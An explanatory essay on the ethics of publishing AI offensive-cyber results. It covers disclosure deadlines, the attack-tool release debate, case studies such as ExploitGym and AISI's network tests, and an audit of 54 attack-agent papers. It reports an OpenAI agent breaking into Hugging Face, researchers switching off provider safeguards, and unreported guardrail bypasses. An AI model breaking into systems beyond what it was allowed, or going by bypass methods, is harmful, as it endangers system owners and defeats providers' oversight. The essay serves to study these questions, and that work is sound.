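# How computer security researchers view publishing AI offensive-cyber capability results

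## How computer security handles dangerous findings

An offensive-cyber capability result is a published finding about an AI system's ability to attack computers, such as the share of known software flaws it exploits. University groups, AI companies and government institutes now publish these results regularly. Many concern AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a browser, using the result of each action to choose the next. The results are dual use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use them.

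Security researchers were arguing about how to handle dangerous findings long before language models existed, and they bring the habits from those arguments to AI. Most of them accept a standard procedure for flaws in a particular product, though they disagree about the timing. The field has never agreed on a procedure for general-purpose attack tools. An AI agent that breaks into computers is much more like a tool than a flaw, and discussing it in terms meant for flaws causes a good deal of confusion.

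### The basic terms

Suppose a company sells a home router, and the page for changing the administrator's password does not check whether the visitor has logged in. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. A script that sets a new password, logs in and takes over the router is an exploit. A researcher who only wants to convince the manufacturer needs just a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real, such as a single web request that changes the password on one test router.

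The missing check is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it. Once the flaw is public, it becomes a one-day (or N-day), which attackers can still use on every router whose owner has not installed the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on users' machines. During that gap, the flaw will usually have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with an identifying number and a short description.

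### Disclosing a flaw

Under full disclosure, the researcher who finds the missing check publishes a description of it, often with working exploit code. The manufacturer, the routers' owners and any attackers find out on the same day.

Researchers began publishing the full details of security flaws because private reports had failed. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) recounts that researchers first reported flaws privately to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and the companies called it "theoretical". Companies fixed flaws only after researchers published the full details. Schneier attributes this to economic incentives. An insecure router hurts its owner far more than its manufacturer, so the manufacturer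 treats the flaw as a public-relations problem, which publicity makes worse.

*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) made the vendors' case against publishing instructions for exploiting flaws. Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center at the time, and worms (programs that spread by themselves between machines) such as Code Red and Nimda had just done billions of dollars of damage. Every worm Culp listed exploited flaws that already had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code, including its file names. Culp argued that administrators needed the patch for a flaw but didn't need instructions for exploiting it.

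This is good evidence that the worm writers copied, but weaker evidence that silence would have stopped them, and Culp granted that people would go on writing worms regardless. His essay also says that patches for these flaws had been available, in some cases for a year, and few people had installed them, which is awkward for both camps. Schneier's argument is about the time before a patch exists, when publicity can hurry a vendor, but these worms did their damage after the patches were released.

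Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, in which the researcher tells the manufacturer privately, works with it on a fix, and publishes once the fix is out. In Culp's version, the researcher waits for the patch and leaves out the exploit steps. Many researchers now set a deadline and publish when it passes, even if there is no fix, so full disclosure remains a threat. Schneier thought private notice worked only while that threat was real. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, had already made this point against an earlier, blunter statement of his.

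Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, has the best-documented deadline. Under its rule from 2021 until November 2026, the team would have sent the router's manufacturer a technical description and the terms of the deadline on day 0. If an update reached users by day 90, the team would publish the details 30 days after the update, to give owners time to install it. A manufacturer that was running late but committed to shipping an update within two weeks would get a two-week extension. Otherwise, the team would publish the details on day 90.

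Google Project Zero (2019) justified its disclosure deadline by describing its researchers' experience without one. For over a decade, they had let vendors choose the disclosure date, an arrangement for which the team reserves the term "coordinated disclosure". Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities under deadlines in time, and the other 95 had become public without a patch. That rate is high, but it is Project Zero's own figure and has no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so some of its fixes may have come faster because other researchers' reports waited longer.

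Project Zero held that publishing the 95 findings barely helped attackers. It argued that a typical report covers only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found another way in. This argument depends on such skill being scarce, and AI is making it less scarce.

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both responded to AI by shortening their disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish 90 days after each report, fixed or not, then after 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both give much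 the same reason, which is that a long embargo made sense when nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime, but now somebody else's model may well find it. Anthropic reports seeing more of this rediscovery, although its announcement gives no rate.

Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws, pull engineers away from more severe bugs that carried no deadline, and lead some companies to stop trying. Project Zero therefore made the schedule gradual. Fox (2026), of the Linux vendor Red Hat, had argued in October in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. The two sides disagree over how many days a vendor gets, but both assume there is a vendor to notify.

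### Releasing attack tools

Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* admits that full disclosure "helps the bad guys", especially since Metasploit reduced the skill needed to turn a published flaw into an attack. Metasploit is a free framework of ready-made exploits that a user can select and point at a target. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, use it every day. It includes EternalBlue, a set of Windows exploits that purportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and drove the WannaCry ransomware attack, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023).

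Telling a vendor about a weakness doesn't settle whether to release a tool that exploits it. Mimikatz, written by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, pulls passwords out of a Windows machine's memory. Delpy told Microsoft about the weakness in 2011, and the company replied that an attacker would need to have compromised the machine already. According to SecurityWeek, a man accosted Delpy after a conference talk and demanded a copy. Delpy gave him one, then released the code publicly because he thought defenders should understand what criminals were likely to use against them. Attackers have since used Mimikatz in NotPetya and BadRabbit, among other attacks. The Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz* describes an intruder using it to collect passwords and move through a US local government's network.

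People have argued over the public release of penetration testing tools since at least the 1990s. The notice for a 2013 conference panel, *Defending the honor of...penetration testing tools*, traces the dispute to SATAN, an early network scanner. The dispute resurfaced in 2019, when Andrew Thompson of the security firm FireEye wrote that unrestricted public release had no viable justification.

One reply, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), argued that defenders need the tools to test their own systems and to learn what an attack looks like, and that restricting them fails anyway. The sellers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, vet their buyers, yet most of the Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet ran cracked copies. Amit Serper, whom Miessler quotes in *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, argued that attackers who lost access to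 a public tool would build something defenders had never seen.

Thompson's side has a good answer to Serper. *Adding to the Dialogue* grants that attackers would probably build their own tools, but argues that they would have to pay for them out of limited budgets. The same post doubts that most organisations can make use of a newly released tool, since many barely manage basic security. Even Hartong (2020), a defender who favours release, locates the benefit in "the more mature detection community" in *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*. Release therefore makes attacks on everyone cheaper, while mostly helping organisations that are already well defended.

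Neither side had much data, as Litvak (2020) noted in *VB2020*. Litvak then traced reused code to map which attackers had adopted which open-source tools, and found that adoption was growing. Even a good map cannot show what the attackers would have done without the tools, which is the point in dispute. Governments did not settle the dispute either. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to its control list. Researchers and vendors protested that the wording would hinder the ordinary sharing of vulnerabilities across borders, and the states narrowed it.

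Some practitioners who used to favour release are now less sure. In *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell of IBM says sharing has usually done more good than harm, partly because attackers needed time and practice to turn a published technique into a working attack. Models trained on those publications shorten that delay, and Fussell expects the best work to move into private groups.

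### Four things an AI paper can publish

Publishing a paper about an AI agent that attacks routers could make four different things public, and each has its own closest precedent.

| Layer | Example | Nearest existing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The agent took over 40 of 100 test routers | Announcing that a flaw exists, without details |
| Method | How the agent plans an attack and which tools it calls | Publishing and teaching attack techniques |
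| Artifact | The agent's code and prompts, or exploits it wrote | The attack-tool dispute, with no settled rule |
| Details of a specific flaw | The missing login check | Coordinated disclosure |

A score, such as a bare success rate, is the easiest kind of result to defend publishing. Project Zero began announcing within about a week that it had reported a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline but no technical details, and Willis (2025) called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Attackers may likewise learn from a score that the effort is worthwhile, but not how to go about it. A score also has the weakness Schneier described, which is that without details, anyone who would rather not believe the claim can call it theoretical.

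Security researchers have long shared their methods freely. Conference talks and courses consist almost entirely of methods, and Project Zero publishes its own to train newcomers and to steer work on structural defences. For AI agents, however, a method is harder to distinguish from an artifact, because a sufficiently full description of an agent may give a competent programmer most of what they need to rebuild it.

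AI researchers who release artifacts have mostly cited Metasploit as a precedent. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking exercises for language models, compares the agent released with it to Metasploit, whose benefits it says "vastly outweigh the risks". *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) cites the same example. *PentestChain* (2026) argues more carefully that its framework adds no new exploit, so the added risk is "one of accessibility and scale, not of capability". That is true, but accessibility and scale were what Thompson's side objected to in 2019. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025), a literature review, points out that anyone who has the source code can disable the safeguards in it.

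The ordinary disclosure rules apply to details of a specific flaw, whether a person or an AI agent found it. If the agent discovers a zero-day, the researchers report it privately and wait before publishing. If it exploits a one-day, the vendor already knows about the flaw, so the researchers only have to decide whether to publish a working exploit while owners are still updating their systems.

Researchers can decide separately whether to publish each layer of their work. In 2024, a University of Illinois group published its agents' success rates but withheld the prompts. An argument for publishing one layer may not apply to another. The argument that the information is already public may hold for a one-day vulnerability but not for the prompts that let an agent exploit it. Schneier's case for putting pressure on vendors is about disclosing flaws, so it gives no reason to release an agent.

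### A capability has no vendor

Someone who has written an exploit for a router can report the flaw to the manufacturer and hold back the code until a patch is out. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that this is "practically infeasible" for an agent. Its makers give it a general goal and a set of tools, and the flaws it will exploit depend on the target its user chooses. They suggest that building one is closer to teaching students how to break in than to writing an exploit. No single manufacturer could be warned and given 90 days to issue a fix.

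The argument covers only the agent, and Happe and colleagues insist that researchers follow the usual process for reporting any flaws it finds. A cautious team could also run its agent on widely used software and report any flaws before releasing the agent's code. This would help only with flaws that today's model can find.

The comparison with Metasploit also fails because of the underlying model. Metasploit's users choose modules from a curated set and aim them themselves, whereas an agent improvises and gets better whenever someone plugs in a better model. The success rate of Cochise, an agent that Happe and Cito built, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models. A researcher who releases an agent because they consider it too weak to do harm is therefore predicting that other people's models won't make it dangerous.

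The company that provides an AI model is the nearest equivalent to a vendor. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A guardrail bypass is a way of getting a model to do what its provider set it to refuse. Ordinary coordinated disclosure works fairly well for these, because researchers can report the bypass to the provider and there is a specific flaw to repair. A general ability to attack computers is harder to fix, since defenders want it too. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Claude Opus, but its safeguards blocked the work. They switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An attacker refused by a provider can do the same, and no provider can recall an open-weight model after its release.

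A provider can still give defenders a head start by limiting public access to a model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. The embargo on each flaw can end once the vendor ships a patch, but no patch will determine when to lift the limits on a model that can find more.

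## Case reports: what research teams published and held back

### The University of Illinois papers

In February 2024, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. Their best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 11 of 15 flaws on test websites. They also tested it on about 50 real sites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data. The group published its success rates and a general account of the method, but not the prompts.

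The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) pointed out in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that existing tools such as sqlmap already found and exploited the same kinds of flaw by brute force, and that the group had not compared its agent with any of them. He also found it strange to withhold details for ethical reasons when the attacks were old and well known.

In April the group moved on to real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 15 known flaws, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue, and rebuilt the vulnerable programs in a sandbox. Their agent used 91 lines of code to connect GPT-4 to a browser, web search, a terminal and a code interpreter. Given the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none.

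The 87% success rate in the abstract means that 13 of 15 flaws were exploited in at least one of five attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, so each successful exploit cost an average of $8.80 ($3.52 / 0.40). The paper compares this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and presents both figures only as estimates.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one. It tended to settle on one type of attack and not go back to try another. The group's next paper, whose abstract Schneier reprinted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, addressed this with a team of agents and reported exploiting "zero-day" flaws. The group used that term for flaws unknown to the agents, whether or not the maintainers knew about them.

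For the one-day paper, the group published the scores, an outline of the method and the list of flaws, all of which were already public. It showed the findings to OpenAI before publication, much as a researcher would notify a vendor, and OpenAI asked it not to release the prompts. The group agreed but offered to share them on request.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the listed flaws, most only a few lines long. The US government's vulnerability database linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, Rohlf thought it had probably fetched these exploits instead of writing its own. When he gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. He added that nobody could verify any of this because the authors had released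 no code, data or outputs, and that releasing them would have put nobody at risk.

The objection about web search holds, because Fang and colleagues did not report a run with the description but without search. Their 87% therefore can't be read as a measure of writing exploits. An agent that finds a public exploit, adapts it and runs it unattended for $8.80 still matters to anyone with an unpatched server, and Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was useful for this sort of automation. The April paper did include the comparison whose absence Rohlf had noted in February, and both Metasploit and the scanner ZAP scored zero. But Fang and colleagues couldn't run those tools on several of the flaws, so the zero scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

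Rohlf was right that withholding material kept others from checking the results, although he did not mention the offer to share prompts on request. Fang and colleagues had the same problem when another team reported much weaker hacking agents. They could not tell why the agents were weaker because that team had not released its agent's details, but they guessed that the prompt made most of the difference. If so, the prompt is both what a checker most needs and what is most worth keeping from an attacker. Rohlf's claim that release was harmless therefore depends on his assumption that attackers already had similar tools. He gave no evidence for that assumption, though it was a reasonable guess about a 91-line program.

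Kang told Axios (*AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*) that people had read the work as a strong claim about current agents, when "what we're really trying to show is actually the trends and capabilities". This doesn't fit well with the papers' titles, which say what agents can do. There was also little evidence for the trend, mainly the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Rohlf's reading was popular among practitioners at the time. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended it to Dailydave, a long-running security mailing list. A worry also came up in the thread that people patch too slowly to keep up with exploits, but Koshy (2024), in *Re*, thought this was probably a separate issue.

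### ExploitGym

Kang was right about the trend. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, introduced a much harder test in May 2026, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120.

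Those are 17% and 13%, well below GPT-4's 87%, but the two tests have little in common. Many of the 2024 flaws were website bugs that a single request could exploit, whereas a kernel exploit has to predict and rearrange memory while other programs are using it. The kernel scores were also soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on the same test later in the year, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

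Wang and colleagues also addressed the objection that had discredited the 87% figure. A separate AI agent reads the record of each successful run and rejects it if the exploit copied a public one or relied on a different flaw. Of Mythos Preview's 226 successful break-ins, 69 did not count, mostly because the model had found an easier flaw. On a sample of 58 runs that people had also judged, one of the two AI judges agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

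The researchers got these results with the usual defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory, switched off. When they switched the defences back on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked. The researchers had also turned off the model providers' safeguards, through programmes for approved researchers. GPT-5.5 exploited no vulnerabilities when OpenAI's default filters were on.

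The paper is far more open than the Illinois ones. It describes the set-up in full and walks through one exploit against V8, from the first crash to the stolen file. The team could publish this much because every flaw in the set already had a patch. They promised to withhold details of any new flaw an agent found until it was fixed or 90 days had passed. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models were tested, are among the paper's authors.

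### Big Sleep

Google's Big Sleep looks for flaws that nobody has reported yet, so coordinated disclosure applies to what it finds. Project Zero built it with Google DeepMind, and in November 2024 they announced its first find in widely used software, a memory error in the database engine SQLite. They had reported the error in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google then published the details of the flaw and described its method, which was to show the agent a recent code change and ask it to look for similar mistakes that remained. It did not release the agent. The team's modest claims gave critics much less to attack than the Illinois titles had. It wrote that a good fuzzer, a program that feeds software odd inputs until it crashes, would probably have done at least as well if someone had written one for that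 target.

Google's later announcements often came before the flaws were fixed. In August 2025 it said that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, but gave no details. By then it was also testing the use of Project Zero's early notices for flaws that Big Sleep found.

Even a notice without technical details may help an attacker more than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents weaken the embargoes open-source projects rely on, because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. A product name and a date reveal little, but they show where an agent might usefully look.

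Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a fixed day, counted from the report, for publishing a flaw's details. It gives the example of a vendor that ships a fix on day 47. Under the old rule, Project Zero would publish the details 30 days after the fix, on day 77. Under the November 2026 rule it publishes them on day 90, so for now a fairly prompt vendor gets longer than before. From February 2027 it will publish them on day 60, 13 days after the fix, and from January 2028 on day 30, before the vendor ships the fix. Silvanovich says Project Zero dropped the 30-day wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero will also stop deciding whether a flaw counts as fixed, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and negotiating over each had become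 unmanageable.

That volume is hardest on volunteers. In late 2025 FFmpeg's developers complained publicly about a Big Sleep report on a decoder for the video format of a 1995 LucasArts game. The flaw was real and they fixed it, but they called such reports "CVE slop" and argued that a company of Google's size should send patches or money along with its deadlines. On severity, Silvanovich argues that a flaw's importance affects how much harm it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it, so minor flaws get the same deadline. That is a sensible rule for how long to keep a flaw secret, but it doesn't help volunteers decide what to fix first.

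In October 2026, Google itself stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). FFmpeg had complained about a correct report of something unimportant, while Google's complaint was about reports that were wrong. Google says a human checks Big Sleep's reports before they are sent, but that addresses only the problem of incorrect reports.

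### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, designed its AI Cyber Challenge to reward patching flaws as well as finding them. The contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams' automated systems large open-source programs with planted flaws. A system scored points for producing an input that triggered a flaw and more points for producing a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program, so a team that only found flaws could not expect to win. Speed and accuracy also affected the score.

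In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws, which were reported privately to the maintainers, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. The $152 is not comparable with the Illinois group's $8.80, which was the cost of one exploit for a flaw that someone had already described.

DARPA then had the systems themselves released as open source, which neither Google nor the Illinois group had done. Four came out when DARPA announced the winners, and the other three were to follow. DARPA had always aimed to give defenders of open-source software and critical infrastructure tools they could run, and it set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on such software and infrastructure.

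The released systems were hard to run because they depended on the competition's cloud set-up and budgets. Research code often has this problem, but it matters to the argument about openness because a defender who can't get a tool working gains nothing from its release. Trail of Bits, which came second, released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. The winners, Team Atlanta, later built a framework called OSS-CRS for using the released systems outside the contest.

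The scoring rule shaped what the teams built, but an attacker who downloads the code can remove the half that patches flaws and keep the half that finds them. These systems stop at an input that triggers the flaw, well short of a full exploit, which was somewhat reassuring in 2025. But ExploitGym gives its agents that kind of input at the start, and nine months after the final, Mythos Preview could turn 157 of these inputs into working exploits.

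### Frontier models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, instead of releasing the model to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company was worried less by the model's skill at finding flaws than by its ability to turn them into working components and chain those into complete attacks.

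Most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. The company described a few patched ones in detail, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the private write-up. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the write-up, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real or serious.

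Some outsiders doubted the claims because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some of them had been discussing an earlier version of the model, and that many of the tests in use were too easy to distinguish the two models. On harder tests, including ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was clearly a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The hashes could not settle this question, but open benchmarks did, without revealing any unpatched flaw.

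By the end of November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic had not published some serious flaws that were past its old 90-day deadline. Maintainers have an extra 30 days to fix these, and the company will publish any that remain unfixed from January 2027, as 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports. Anthropic has therefore been more lenient than its written deadline, but will soon be much stricter with maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. It allows more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

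The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had test results to report rather than a set of software flaws. It published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1, along with a longer technical report. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

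AISI also disclosed the conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Because of this mistake, the score of 12 out of 12 may overstate how the models would do on the network as designed. The disclosure lets readers take the mistake into account, which Rohlf could not do for web search in 2024. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found a similar rise on real, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

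The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A score is enough to support such general advice, but a company would need to see how the models got in to know which of its own controls would fail.

Nobody in any of these cases measured what attackers did afterward. The Illinois group may have kept a useful prompt from criminals, or criminals may have quickly written a better one, and its papers don't show which. These are also the cases that attracted attention, so a team that quietly dropped a paper would not appear among them. An audit of 54 papers gives a better idea of what researchers ordinarily do.

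## Audits and stated positions: what researchers do and say

### An audit of 54 papers

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviews 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an AI agent for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledged that criminals could also use such work, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure.

They found 35 of the papers by searching Scopus, a database of published research, in June 2026 and screening 215 results. They found the other 19, all preprints, by checking which papers had cited two early papers in the field. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that its authors had run against a target. Benchmarks, capability evaluations and programs that only write exploits did not count. The audit therefore includes the Illinois group's one-day paper and its sequel, but not ExploitGym or AISI's reports.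 An earlier version of the audit covered 15 papers, so its percentages differ.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points. They took most of these from the conferences' ethics rules and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US government statement of ethical principles for computing research.

| Point | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics discussion | 20 had a separate section, 17 discussed ethics elsewhere |
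| Who benefits | All named someone, 30 named two or more groups |
| Harms and benefits | 24 gave both, 4 of them weighed the two and justified going ahead |
| Dual use | 31 acknowledged it |
| Better future models | 9 considered their effect, 2 of them saw that abuse would also get easier |
| Protecting the test environment | 49 described at least one safeguard |
| Ethics board | 9 might have needed a review but mentioned none, 1 mentioned a screening |
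| New vulnerabilities | 1 found any, and told the vendor |
| Guardrail bypasses | 9 used one, none mentioned reporting it to the model's provider |
| Release | 21 published code, 6 printed full attack prompts, 4 withheld or restricted code for security reasons, 23 did not mention release |
| Advice for defenders | 17 gave some, 4 of them gave advice specific to AI attackers |

The 15% figure depends heavily on what counts as a countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted reporting a flaw or a bypass, restricting access for stated security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as hardening systems, raises the figure to a third. It rises to 70% if the 23 papers that did not mention release are all assumed to have withheld code for safety, but that is a generous assumption. The definition also favors one side of the argument over openness, because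 withholding code can count as a countermeasure but publishing it never does. A researcher who believes defenders need the code would say that the 21 papers that published code helped defenders.

Explicit withholding was rare. All four papers that did it are preprints, and two of them come from the Illinois group.

Papers that released code or attack prompts acknowledged dual use more often than papers that released neither (19 of 27, or 70%, against 12 of 27, or 44%). Researchers who put an attack tool online have more reason to expect questions about misuse. Of the 27 papers that released nothing, 23 gave no reason, and many of their authors may never have thought of it as a safety decision. Preprints may explain part of the gap, since they released material more often than the other papers (68% against 40%) and also discussed ethics more. The gap is only seven papers, so it could also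 be chance.

The finding on guardrail bypasses is harder to excuse, because researchers who build an attack agent can notify the model's provider, much as they would notify a software vendor. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as a by-product of getting an agent to run. One of the nine papers is their own, from 2023. Some of the bypasses may have been well-known tricks that would have taught a provider little, but the audit does not record which were new. For three papers, including both from Illinois, researchers did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had observed.

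The audit records only what papers state, so a team that reported a bypass without saying so in its paper would count as silent. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, not as evidence of misconduct. They also scored five of their own papers, but two AI models scored the whole set as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

In Happe and Cito's audit, 68% of papers discussed ethics, a high share for computer security. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, checked all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that only 315 (27%) did. The comparison is rough, since many of the papers in the larger set that didn't discuss ethics were proofs or system designs with no obvious victim.

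### What the conferences require

Those four conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), CCS and NDSS. In 2026, all four reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. According to Happe and Cito, USENIX Security and S&P required a separate ethics section in every paper, while CCS and NDSS asked for one only in some cases. CCS referred authors to USENIX's rules for details. NDSS told authors to anticipate harm from publishing their research as well as from conducting it.

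USENIX had the most detailed rules. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, and list which harms they had reduced and which they had not. They also had to explain separately why they had decided to do the work and to publish it. The guidelines add that sometimes the right decision is not to publish.

USENIX Security also required authors to share their artifacts when they submitted a paper, and to keep them public if it was accepted. Authors could withhold material if they gave a good reason, and USENIX mentioned zero-day exploits as a possible case. Reviewers would reject the paper if the reason did not satisfy them. CCS asks for an appendix on artifacts, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy checks artifacts against the quality badges authors request.

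For an attack agent, the ethics rules conflict with the sharing rules, because the most direct way to reduce harm is to keep the agent private, which the sharing rules discourage. USENIX's 2026 exception covered attack methods that someone could misuse "before defenses are deployed". That suits an exploit, which can be patched, but an agent has no patch to wait for, so reviewers would have to either accept the excuse indefinitely or refuse it.

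For its 2027 conference, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, and kept the artifact appendix compulsory. Researchers who build an attack agent must now explain in writing why they are keeping it private, but they have to justify releasing it only if a reviewer asks. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for secrecy, without assuming that defences will arrive later. It also asks authors to show reviewers the artifacts in confidence where possible, even if they will never be public. This would partly answer Rohlf's complaint that nobody could check the Illinois results, though only for papers that go through peer review.

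Happe and Cito predict that rules like these will produce more discussion of harm without much more mitigation. Authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might suffer. An agent tested in an isolated lab does not usually trigger an ethics review, and one that reuses known attacks produces no new flaw to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders. USENIX's 2026 wording somewhat supports their prediction, since authors could comply by listing a harm as unmitigated.

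The prediction is untested, because most of the 54 papers predate the rules. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a CCS 2026 study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, offers some evidence on how authors respond to compulsory ethics sections in general. It reports that USENIX Security rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle after it made the section compulsory in 2025, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of the 20 researchers interviewed said that writing about ethics helped them reflect on their work. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

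A bigger problem is that the leading conferences' rules cover almost none of this literature. Only one of the 54 audited papers, *PentestGPT*, is listed as appearing at one of the four. The rest came out as preprints, in journals or at other conferences. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees were not worried about rejected work appearing elsewhere, because they thought such papers have "basically no impact". That may be true for an academic career, but attackers don't care where a tool was published, and the Illinois papers drew wide attention as preprints. One interviewee hoped that smaller conferences would copy the leading ones, which would help but would not affect preprints.

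### What interviews add

There seems to be no representative survey of how security researchers view the publication of AI attack results. The interviews by Hantke and colleagues, and another 24 by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, covered research ethics in general. The interviewees in both studies had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their peers.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that researchers had no shared method for deciding what is ethical. They mostly tried to balance harm against benefit, relying on instinct, experience and what their advisers had taught them. They disagreed about whether conferences should publish work done by questionable means. One wanted such work rejected instantly, while another thought everything should be published, within some regulations, so that others could learn from the mistakes. They mostly agreed that a paper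 should stay unpublished if publication itself would do the harm. This principle is the most relevant to an attack agent, but it doesn't settle whether releasing a particular agent would do harm.

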